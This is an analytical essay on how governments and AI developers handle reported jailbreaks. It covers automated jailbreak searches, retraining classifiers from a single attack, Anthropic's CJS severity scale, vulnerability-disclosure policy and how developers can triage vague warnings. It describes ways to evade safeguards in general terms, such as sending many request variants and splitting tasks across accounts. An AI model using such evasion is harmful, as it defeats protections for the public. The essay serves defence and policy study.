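OpenAI's internal search for jailbreaks gives a clearer measurement of a single fix. The company used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the best jailbreak from this search and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely weakened the model. With the initial safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks. After OpenAI added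 further protections, it succeeded on none. OpenAI could measure the effect of these protections because it had the jailbreak itself and a fixed set of tasks to test it on.

The government testers' reports were so useful partly because the developers had given the testers detailed information beforehand. OpenAI gave UK AISI the exact wording of its policies, the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and live results from its classifiers. Anthropic shared classifier scores and documents on how its safeguards fit together. A tester who can see which classifier flagged a message, and how high the score was, can tell the developer which safeguard failed. A company testing a product from the outside, as Amazon did with Fable 5, normally sees only the answer or the refusal. Inside access also makes the safeguards look somewhat weaker than they would to an ordinary attacker,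 who lacks it.

A reproduction is still useful after the first fix. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), a post about a more capable model, OpenAI describes rerunning the jailbreaks from its earlier tests to make sure that the new safeguards still stop them. Programmers call this regression testing. A developer that had only a description of a jailbreak could not do this, because it would have nothing to rerun.

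### Can one example be enough?

UK AISI sent OpenAI many reports over several months, but a government reluctant to share might give a developer only one example, so it matters how much the developer can do with one. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six families of jailbreak, using GPT-4o and two smaller open models, each protected by a classifier that screens requests before they reach the model.

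For each family, the researchers gave the defence one successful attack. A language model summarised the strategy behind it and then wrote imitations aimed at other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per family. The researchers tried five ways of using this material. The best was to retrain the classifier on the imitations and harmless questions from real users, then set its threshold so that it refused about as many harmless questions as before.

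Retraining cut the success rate of new attacks from the same families by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of altered versions of each attack, which the classifier had not seen, by 93.6%. A simpler method, in which a language model wrote text patterns for a filter to match, did well on the original attacks but much worse on the altered ones.

When the researchers retrained the classifier on copies of the single example, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over the original and altered versions. When they retrained it on the full set of imitations, the rate was about 1.3%.

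These numbers are impressive, but the one example was a complete, working prompt, so the defence had most of a full reproduction. The experiment gives some reason to think a detailed description might also help, since the model that wrote the imitations began by summarising the strategy. But that model also had the original prompt to copy from, and Peng and colleagues did not test a description alone.

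The altered attacks may also have been easier to detect than real ones, because the researchers chose them in advance and nobody studied the retrained classifier to find a way around it. The paper acknowledges that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to exploit its peculiarities. The false-alarm rate may also be higher in practice than in the test, because the harmless test questions came from the same collection as those used in training.

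More recent cases are consistent with this. Anthropic's June classifier and OpenAI's fix for its internally found jailbreak stopped all or nearly all attempts, but each targeted a known attack. UK AISI's rounds with GPT-5.6 were a harder test because skilled people with inside information looked for a new attack after each fix.

Some of the recent improvement also comes from blocking more requests overall. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of its earlier models, and that this can interfere with harmless use. A developer can nearly always lower an attack's success rate by refusing more requests, so a figure for blocked attacks means little unless the developer also reports how often harmless requests are blocked.

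In June 2026, the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. The proof does not establish how long it would take to find a bypass, and a developer can still make the search slow and expensive.

Whether quick repair is good enough depends on what an attacker can do before the repair is made. Peng and colleagues point out that quick repair is suited to misuse requiring a long series of exchanges, because the developer has a chance to notice and respond. If a single answer could cause serious harm, a repair made after the first successful attack comes too late, however few examples it needs.

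### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A developer with a full reproduction still has to decide how urgent the problem is, and officials have to decide whether it justifies restricting a product. Anthropic proposed the CJS scale so that both could describe the risk in the same terms. It covers only cyber jailbreaks, and Anthropic defines it by four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if the model also produces many useless answers and the attacker needs expertise to sort through them.
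- **Breadth of capability gain** is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort it takes to get from knowing the technique to running a working attack. The skill in question here is skill at using language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking.
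- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, scores 0.

An assessor adds up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

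If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, even if the technique is public, simple and works on everything. The reasoning is that an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak that provides only what other tools already offer.

Assessors can use their judgement to raise the provisional level but not to lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak has already produced something very dangerous, such as details of a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it because the developer cannot fix the problem soon, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another one.

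According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic gives its highest rating, CJS-4, to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. It gives its lowest, CJS-0, to help with a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials.

Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, Anthropic would treat the jailbreak as serious. If a model did the same today, the jailbreak would rate only CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell and the jailbreak would add no capability.

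A rating can therefore change over time without any change to the model. It can fall when a rival releases a model with the same abilities, or rise when, for instance, a confidential technique leaks and its discoverability score goes up. Two assessors may disagree because they scored the same jailbreak a few months apart.

CNAS proposed four axes of its own on June 26, a few days before Anthropic outlined its criteria. Three of them overlap with the CJS scale. Universality resembles breadth, but it also measures whether a technique works across unrelated fields, such as hacking and biology, which a scale limited to cyber jailbreaks cannot capture. Unlocks measures how dangerous the resulting content is and gives low scores to abilities that are already available, so it is close to capability gain. Diffusion measures how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, which covers discoverability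 and part of ease of weaponisation.

The remaining CNAS axis, depth, has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft. Depth distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single question and answer from one that keeps working through a long conversation or an extended task the model carries out on its own. Its absence seems a real gap in the CJS scale, because UK AISI's most worrying findings about GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 involved long tasks. CNAS offers no scores and no method for combining the axes, so officials using its version would have to weigh them case by case.

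The main outside criticism draws on experience with ordinary software. For nearly two decades, companies have rated software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each one from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter on software security, argues that organisations came to rely too heavily on those scores. A CVSS score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped using the scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies.

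Resilient Cyber expects the same trouble with jailbreaks. The CJS scale gives a technique the same rating whether it is used on a customer-service chatbot, where it is a minor matter, or on a model that controls a company's servers, where it could be disastrous. That is a serious problem for businesses deciding how to protect themselves. It matters less when a government and a developer are discussing a jailbreak of a model that anyone can use, because they have to consider all its possible uses anyway.

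The newsletter also objects to AI companies owning the scale that rates their own products, and would prefer that an independent body run it. It favors the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a project of the security non-profit OWASP. The writer is a founding member of AIVSS and admits bias, though Anthropic is also represented among the founders. The concern is still fair, because under the zero rule a developer can lower a finding to CJS-0 by showing that other models can do the same thing, and the developer might choose those models and run the comparison itself.

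Anthropic called its July version an early draft and asked for comments. In September, OpenAI wrote that it was working with industry partners to define a common jailbreak rating system, but did not say whether it meant Anthropic's. The industry evidently had not yet settled on a system.

### Scoring the June finding

According to Anthropic, less capable models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit demonstration as in Amazon's report. If that is correct, the technique in the report provides no capability gain, and the finding is CJS-0.

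The government's side is harder to score because officials described the finding in broad terms. According to CNAS, the jailbreak apparently let researchers extract information useful for cyberattacks. That doesn't establish how much an attacker would gain, since much public information is also useful for cyberattacks. CNAS also reports that the administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", which describes the source and has no bearing on any of the four axes. Unnamed sources told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. The table uses this stronger claim.

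| Axis | On Anthropic's facts | On the strongest version of the government's case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because other available models did the same work | High, because Fable 5's underlying model is better at hacking than any other |
| Breadth | Not needed; probably low, since Anthropic says the technique unlocked one borderline behaviour | High, because the full range of abilities would be open |
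| Ease of weaponisation | Not needed; Moussouris noted several manual steps | Unknown |
| Discoverability | Not needed | Uncertain: six companies found a way in within days, but they reported it privately |
| Result | CJS-0 | Well above CJS-0, with the exact level depending on the last two axes |

Both sides could apply the scale honestly and still reach very different scores, because they disagree about what the technique can do. Amazon's test cases were too easy to settle this, but someone with the prompts could try them on targets that weaker models cannot handle. Anthropic's score of zero would be wrong if Fable 5 succeeded on those targets, while the government's case would look much weaker if it failed repeatedly.

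The draft is also consistent with both sides of the disagreement between Anthropic and Sacks about severity. Its question about how far a single successful jailbreak takes an attacker could refer to the answers Amazon obtained or to the most anyone could obtain with the same technique. Anthropic could clarify which it means in a later draft.

An assessor who doesn't know the technique, target or output behind a warning can't score it on any of the axes, and giving it a 0 or a 4 would be a guess. This matters because Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. The officials who called on June 12 wanted the kind of response that Anthropic reserves for the worst jailbreaks, but by Anthropic's account they had not given it the information it would need to confirm that this was one.

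## Why would a government withhold the details, and are the reasons good?

Officials who spoke to reporters about the June 12 letter gave several reasons for restricting Fable 5, but none for leaving the specific concern out of the letter. Governments sometimes have good reasons to withhold details, most of which come from intelligence work and long experience with ordinary software flaws.

An official can withhold the source, meaning who found the flaw and how the government learned of it, or the flaw itself, meaning the technique and the harm it might allow. A developer can usually manage without the source but can repair very little without knowing the flaw. Several of the usual reasons for silence are good reasons to withhold the source but not the flaw.

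### Protecting whoever supplied the information

Suppose the NSA learns of a jailbreak by reading a foreign hacking group's messages. If the developer blocks the technique a few days later, the group may realise that its messages are being read and change how it communicates. The agency would then lose a source that might have warned of later attacks. If the source were a person instead, that person could go to prison or be killed. A developer cannot judge this risk from outside, and officials are right to take it seriously.

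Engineers, however, don't need to know where a prompt came from to train a classifier on it. The hard case is a technique that only a handful of people know, because blocking it may be enough to expose the source. But AI developers update their safeguards often, so a group whose jailbreak stops working cannot easily tell whether someone reported it, the developer's own testers found it or a broader update caught it. An agency might reasonably ask for a short delay while it protects its source, but a long one is harder to defend because in this example hostile people already have the jailbreak.

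The reported suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos may have come from a source that officials needed to protect. But that suspicion was about who was using the model, and protecting its source would not explain silence about a jailbreak that an American company had reported.

Officials may also have promised confidentiality to whoever reported the flaw. An employee who reports a problem at their own company may fear losing their job, and a company may not want to embarrass a business partner. If officials reveal one name, the next person who finds a flaw may not report it. Officials can normally keep such a promise by removing the name, and perhaps rewriting the report if its test cases would identify the author. In June there was little confidentiality left to protect, since Amazon had probably already given Anthropic its findings.

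Some confidentiality promises cover the flaw as well. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that US agencies buy some software flaws under non-disclosure agreements, which sellers want when they hope to sell the same flaw to other customers. The promise then protects the seller's income while leaving everyone who uses the product exposed. The government chose to accept those terms, so they are a weak excuse for not telling the vendor. Someone who reports a jailbreak out of concern has no similar reason to keep it from the developer, and officials can ask at the start for permission to pass it on.

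### Keeping the technique from spreading

Officials may worry that someone at the developer will leak the method, or that a hacker will steal it from the company's systems. This worry is stronger for jailbreaks than for most software flaws, because a jailbreak prompt can work as soon as someone pastes it into a chat window. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, found that turning an exploitable software flaw into a fully working attack took a median of 22 days.

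But developers already handle many dangerous jailbreaks, including those their own testers find, and they guard the model itself, which would be more valuable to a thief. The finder and the officials can also leak the method. If officials distrust particular employees, they can take the report to the head of security or the chief executive. They would have good reason to hide the flaw from the whole company only if they distrusted its leadership, which would be a more serious problem than the jailbreak.

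Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products, sends the vendor a detailed technical description when it reports a flaw (Google Project Zero, 2019). Under a trial policy that Willis (2025) announced, it also tells the public within about a week that it has found something, and names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but withholds the technical details. In June 2026 the developer received only the kind of limited warning that Project Zero gives the public.

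A better reason for withholding some details is to keep a test fair. A developer that has seen every test case can make its model pass without fixing the underlying weakness. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, for instance, a classifier retrained only on copies of one attack let through far more attacks than one retrained on many variations. An evaluator therefore needs a held-out test and may need to keep it secret for as long as it tests the model.

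This justifies withholding some examples of the flaw, but the evaluator can still share others. An evaluator with 600 good variations of an attack could give the developer half and keep the other 300, which is about enough to show that a fix lets through fewer than 1% of attempts. Keeping all 600 would leave the developer unable to make a fix to test.

### Urgency and bargaining power

An official who believes an attack may be hours away should call the developer without waiting for a polished report. Lawyers may need time to clear classified material, and a company can take a model offline without knowing exactly what is wrong with it.

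Software security handles urgent cases by shortening the vendor's deadline, which means the vendor needs the technical details sooner. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* normally gives a vendor 90 days before the team publishes, but only seven if someone is already using the flaw to attack people. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the team is also reducing its normal deadline, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

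Urgency could explain why the first call to Anthropic on June 12 was vague, but it is a weaker explanation for the letter that arrived about four hours later. Officials may have had little to pass on, since Jassy had told them about the finding by phone and Anthropic says the evidence it received was verbal. But they could still have written down what they had heard and asked Amazon for the rest. Once the models were offline that night, urgency was no longer a reason to withhold anything.

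Officials might withhold details to gain bargaining power. They would be unlikely to give this reason in public, and there is no direct evidence that it influenced the June letter. If a regulator names one flaw, the developer can fix it and declare the matter closed. Officials who are also worried about the model's general abilities or the company's conduct might win broader commitments by not specifying the flaw. The June controls did end with commitments about Anthropic's future conduct, which is consistent with this strategy but also with officials discovering new concerns during the negotiation.

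Secrecy adds little legitimate bargaining power, because officials could have explained the problem and kept the licence requirement until they were satisfied. It also stops the company from checking the finding. Anthropic had a report that it believed was the right one, and without it could not have argued that other models gave the same results. A finding that fails such a check is a poor basis for restricting a product, and if the finding is sound, the delay leaves people exposed. Bargaining power therefore does not justify hiding the source or the flaw. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about jailbreaks it finds itself, and secrecy may discourage developers from doing so.

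### Keeping a flaw for the government's own use

Intelligence agencies and police sometimes break into computers through zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the vendor does not know about. Here the government has to hide the flaw itself, because a vendor that knows of it will probably fix it. Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended the practice in a 2017 post, writing that agencies could use some flaws against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017).

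Lillian Ablon, who co-wrote the RAND study, makes a related argument in Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*. If a government publishes a flaw that its adversaries don't know about, they can protect themselves against it while keeping their own secret flaws in reserve, so stockpiling it is the better choice. If the adversaries already know about the flaw, her reasoning favours disclosure.

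How well these arguments apply to AI depends on the flaw. The attack CAISI built against ChatGPT Agent could take over another user's session, so a spy agency could use something like it against a target, much as it would use an ordinary software exploit. A jailbreak usually just gets the model to help the person typing. A US agency that wants this help has easier ways to get it, such as the classified contract the NSA was discussing with Anthropic. Ablon's point about adversaries is also weaker for jailbreaks, because a foreign government does not become safer when Anthropic blocks one in Claude.

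An agency might still want to leave a jailbreak open to watch who uses it. It would usually need the developer's help to do this, because the developer has the usage logs. The agency might also want to use the technique on a foreign model with the same weakness. That would be a real advantage, but Americans would remain exposed to the same technique in the meantime.

### How the US government decides whether to tell a vendor

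The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. Several agencies make the decision together, weighing the competing interests, or "equities", at stake. Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, explains in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2016) that the NSA's director once made this decision alone. When the Soviet Union used its own communications technology, the NSA could break it without putting American companies at risk. The internet changed this, because everyone now uses much the same products.

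President Bush initiated the modern process for deciding whether to disclose security vulnerabilities in 2008, and a charter followed in 2010. According to Zero Day, agencies largely failed to follow it until 2014. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked a collection of the NSA's hacking tools. The Trump administration published a revised charter in November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) says this followed demands for more openness.

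Under the 2017 charter, the National Security Council oversees the process and the NSA serves as its secretariat. The review board has members from the departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, and from the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department. Nobody from outside the government has a seat, including vendors.

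The board weighs four sets of interests:

- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how easily others could find and exploit the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether a patch is likely to reach users.
- **Intelligence and law enforcement:** how useful the flaw is, and whether agencies could get the same information another way.
- **Business:** how vendors and their customers would react if they learned that the government had known.
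- **Foreign relations:** how disclosure or silence would affect other countries' dealings with the United States.

The default is to disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's paper for Anthropic and once worked on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for weighing the risk. Even Microsoft struggled to estimate how many medical devices, bank machines and other systems contained a given piece of its code.

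In the procedure Zero Day describes, an agency that finds a flaw submits a description and recommends whether to disclose it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five days to respond. If they cannot agree, the board votes. The agency has seven business days to carry out a decision to disclose, while a decision to withhold comes up for review every year. If the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting the flaw, the board must reconsider within one business day. The board can also choose a middle course, such as telling only selected organisations or informing the vendor by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain.

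The review has large exceptions. It doesn't cover flaws that agencies buy under a non-disclosure agreement or flaws that foreign governments share under certain agreements. Agencies must still report these exclusions to the board's chair. The 2017 charter also makes an exception for sensitive operations.

The latest published figures are for the 2023 fiscal year. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page, reports that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to vendors or the public. Of these, 29 were first submitted that year and 10 in earlier years. ODNI does not know how many the vendors patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

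The page also omits the number of flaws the government kept. Officials used to claim they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that was still true of the new submissions in 2023, the board reviewed at most 32 and kept about three. This would fit Healey's earlier estimate that the government probably keeps fewer than ten zero-days each year. But the estimate leaves out everything the exceptions cover, and nobody outside the government can check whether the 90% figure still holds.

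Agencies had kept the ten older flaws secret for at least a year before deciding to disclose them. Moussouris infers that at each earlier review, the board decided the risk had not risen enough to justify disclosure. ODNI does not explain why the decision changed. If it changed because other hackers had found the same flaws, that would be valuable evidence about how safe it is to keep such flaws secret.

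Congress requires an annual classified report that includes the number of flaws submitted and disclosed. A public appendix should exist for every year since 2018, but the one for 2023 was the only one available when Senator Ron Wyden released it near the end of the Biden administration. Apart from these reporting duties, the process is set by policy, which a president can change. Healey told Zero Day that the Trump administration might decide that agencies were disclosing too much and make secrecy the default.

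Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own Equities Process in November 2018. It also starts from a preference for disclosure. Technical experts from across GCHQ consider each flaw first, and difficult cases go to a committee chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. At least once a year, GCHQ reviews the flaws it has kept secret. Other departments play a smaller part than in the United States, but someone whose main job is defence has the final say in disputed cases.

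### Does the process cover AI models?

The 2017 charter does not mention AI models. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system that someone could exploit, or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The conventional software flaws in CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent easily fit this definition.

A jailbreak fits the charter less well because it can succeed without exposing, altering or blocking access to any of the developer's information, and any harm may happen elsewhere. The charter also leaves out mere misuse of a device's existing features, and an agency could describe many jailbreaks that way. One could still argue that a safety classifier is part of an information system and that a jailbreak exploits a weakness in it.

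The source of the report also makes it unclear whether the VEP applies. Zero Day describes a process for flaws that the US government, its contractors or its foreign partners discover, whereas Amazon volunteered a finding about another company's product. The VEP probably covers ordinary software flaws in AI products, but it is doubtful that it covers jailbreaks. An agency that knows of a jailbreak may therefore have no deadline for deciding what to do with it, and no duty to consult agencies that would argue for disclosure.

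### What happened with EternalBlue

The NSA's secrets have leaked before. The agency built an exploit called EternalBlue from a flaw in Windows and reportedly used it for more than five years before warning Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to spread to computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, according to The Washington Times (2017). Many victims had not installed the patch. An AI developer can update a model on its own servers for everyone at once, so a late warning would do less damage, but the developer still needs the warning before it can act.

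### How often do others find the same flaw?

Other people can learn of a secret flaw through a leak or by finding it themselves. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years until researchers at Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other in 2014. Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure how common such independent discoveries are.

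Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. They found that after a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter were gone within a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Some flaws disappear because a vendor rewrites the code without noticing them, so these lifetimes don't measure rediscovery alone.

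*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined records of more than 2,600 flaws in four products, nearly all rated high or critical in severity. It counted a flaw as rediscovered when two different parties reported it before it became public. By that measure, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser (195 of 1,798), 14% for the Firefox browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system (77 of 352). OpenSSL had only two duplicates among 57 flaws. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

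An older, higher figure from this research still circulates. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* gives the original result, that others rediscovered 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. The blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) objected that a merger of two records in Google's database does not prove that two people found the same flaw. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes soon after publication. Some of the Chrome duplicates were repeat reports from one person or from Google's automated testing system. The researchers checked the records by hand and published the lower figures that October.

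Even the corrected rate is more than twice RAND's. Herr and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data and method. RAND studied flaws that professionals had turned into working exploits and kept secret, and many had probably taken skill to find. The other study used flaws that people had reported in popular products, where many bug hunters search the same code with similar tools. RAND's collection is probably closer to what an intelligence agency would hold. Someone else had already found one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers leak, or 20%, but Herr and colleagues warn against reading much into so small a sample.

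Both studies omit the most important group here, foreign agencies that find a flaw and quietly use it, because those agencies don't file reports. The true rates are therefore probably higher than the measured ones.

The rates at which different people find the same flaw have probably also risen since 2017. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably speeding up both the discovery of flaws and their exploitation. Herr and colleagues had noted that a widely available tool makes it more likely that malicious people will find the same flaws. If everyone searches the same code with the same few AI models, more of them should find the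 same flaws.

Healey and Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the coming surge in flaws requires changes to the VEP. Ofonagoro points out in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (2026) that faster discovery could leave governments with fewer secret flaws to use.

### Are jailbreaks easier to rediscover?

No comparable study of jailbreaks seems to exist, but several things suggest a higher rate. Someone looking for a jailbreak needs no source code and often no programming skill. Anyone with an account can try a prompt and see within seconds whether it worked. People also share successful prompts, and some techniques work on several companies' models, so a person testing one model may discover a weakness in another.

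The search is also harder because the developer can watch for people attacking its safeguards and ban their accounts, and because at least one of Anthropic's methods has withstood long red-teaming. Two people are unlikely to write the same long prompt, but they may well use the same strategy, which is what a developer most needs to know about.

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 quickly. This shows that skilled testers can find a jailbreak fast, but not how often they rediscover one that someone else has already found. Companies that pay for jailbreak reports could provide better evidence of rediscovery by publishing how often two people submit the same technique.

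Even when new jailbreaks are this easy to find, reporting one can be worthwhile because a single repair can stop many attacks. Peng and colleagues blocked nearly all the attacks in a family after seeing one example. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* argues that fixing one flaw in ordinary software is real progress if the program has six, but makes no noticeable difference if it has 6,000. That argument assumes each repair removes only one flaw, which is too pessimistic for jailbreaks. The ease of finding jailbreaks also weakens the case for secrecy, since hiding one protects little when attackers can find plenty of others.

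### How the risk grows with time

Suppose the chance that someone else finds a particular flaw is *r* every year. The chance that nobody finds it in a given year is 1 − *r*, so the chance that it stays secret for *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The chance that someone has found it by then is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*.

The table applies this formula to three rates from the 2017 studies and two invented ones that might suit jailbreaks. The last column is for an agency that thinks another party finding the vulnerability would do ten times as much harm as its own secrecy does good. For that agency, secrecy stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery reaches 10%.

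| Yearly rate | Found within a month | Found within a year | Found within three years | Time until the chance reaches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 0.5% | 5.7% | 16% | About 22 months |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, overall) | 1.1% | 12.7% | 33% | About 9 months |
| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 2.0% | 21.9% | 52% | About 5 months |
| 50% (invented) | 5.6% | 50% | 88% | About 8 weeks |
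| 90% (invented) | 17% | 90% | 99.9% | About 17 days |

At RAND's rate, an agency with these priorities could keep a flaw for nearly two years. At 50%, it would have to disclose within two months, and a yearly review like the VEP's would come much too late. Even at 90%, a delay of a few days to protect a source is defensible, because the chance that someone else finds the flaw in the first week is only about 4%.

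If an agency holds ten flaws and each discovery is independent, RAND's rate implies a 44% chance that someone else finds at least one within a year. An agency that judges each flaw separately could easily overlook this combined risk.

The formula is only a rough guide. Real rates aren't constant, since the easiest flaws tend to turn up early and those that survive are probably harder to find. Some people who find a flaw will report it, as Amazon did, so discovery does not always lead to harm. Leaks, however, raise the risk. If the secret also has a 5% yearly chance of leaking from the government, a rediscovery rate of 12.7% becomes a combined yearly risk of about 17%.

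The June case might be more extreme than the last row of the table. If the six companies in Fox Business' account independently found the same technique within about three days of Fable 5's release, keeping it from Anthropic would have given the public almost no protection. But if five of them were repeating what Amazon had told them, the episode is not evidence of how easily others could have found it.

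## What can a developer do when told only that a problem exists?

A developer told only that a flaw exists cannot repair it yet, but it can learn much more about the flaw and make it harder to exploit. CNAS has proposed that officials who learn of a jailbreak reproduce the attack, test it on other companies' models, judge its severity and choose a response to match. A developer with only a warning has no attack to reproduce, so it has to spend the first few hours on other work.

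### The first calls

The developer should first check that the warning really comes from the government. Otherwise, someone impersonating an official could get a rival's product taken offline or trick engineers into revealing where their safeguards are weakest. Software can now imitate a known voice, so the safest check is to hang up and call back on a number the company already had. A second agency can also confirm the warning, and for a US developer the obvious choice is its usual contact at CAISI. These checks take minutes, but they only establish who is calling, not whether the caller is right or whether the company is legally required to comply.

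Each side should then name one technical contact. Chief executives are a poor choice because they are often unavailable and may not know the answers. Wired reporter Hugo Lowell wrote that Amazon's Andy Jassy first tried to phone Dario Amodei, and called the Treasury Secretary only when Amodei did not pick up. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this account but finds it hard to believe, since Amodei was not the only person at Anthropic with authority. Even so, officials and companies will need to know whom else to call. After the June dispute, Anthropic said it was setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

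Officials who cannot describe the flaw may still be able to answer short questions about it.

| Question | What the developer can do with the answer | What the answer gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feared harm in hacking, biology or another field? | Tighten the right classifier and call in the right experts | Very little, since attackers already try every field |
| Which product is affected? | Leave the others alone | Very little |
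| Does the flaw unlock one behaviour or many? | Tell a narrow jailbreak from a universal one | Very little |
| Has anyone used it in a real attack? | Decide whether to act within hours or days | Possibly a lot, if an agency learned of it by watching attackers |
| Does it work on other companies' models? | Compare notes with rivals and judge whether withdrawing one model would help | Something about what officials have tested or heard |
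| By when do officials want action, and what happens after that? | Plan the work | Nothing about the flaw |

Suppose there are four possible fields and three products, and the next three questions have two possible answers each. That makes 96 combinations. A thief who obtained all the answers would still know almost nothing about the wording of a prompt, but the developer would have much less to search.

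Officials can reveal information by refusing to answer a question. If they answer five of the six questions but will not say whether anyone has used the flaw in an attack, the developer may reasonably guess that someone has. Agreeing in advance which questions officials will always answer and which they will always decline would avoid this.

### Searching stored conversations

While the developer waits for answers, it can look through its records of what people have asked the model. It does not know the method, so it cannot search for particular wording and has to look for suspicious results or behaviour instead.

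A developer can run a stricter classifier over stored answers to find those that should never have reached the user. It can also look for accounts that received many refusals and then an answer. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a request in the hope that one will work. Such a series stands out even though any single request in it may look unremarkable. Automated comparison of many requests can also make spying and extortion campaigns easier to detect.

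These searches are good at finding noisy attackers and obviously dangerous answers, but they often miss attacks that look like ordinary work. The conversations in Amazon's tests, for instance, probably looked much like those of thousands of honest programmers. A search can also miss someone who needs only a few tries, or who splits a task among several accounts or several companies' models.

The number of conversations is also a problem. Suppose people have 500 million conversations with a model in a month, and a search wrongly flags one in 1,000. Reviewers would have about 500,000 harmless conversations to read. If officials gave the day someone used the technique, reviewers would have about 17,000. If officials also said the technique concerned hacking, and 5% of conversations did, reviewers would have about 830, which a small team could read in a day or two. The date is therefore worth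 asking for, although an agency with a source to protect may not want to give it.

If a developer searches for the flaw and finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the flaw doesn't exist and somewhat better evidence that nobody has used it often or carelessly.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

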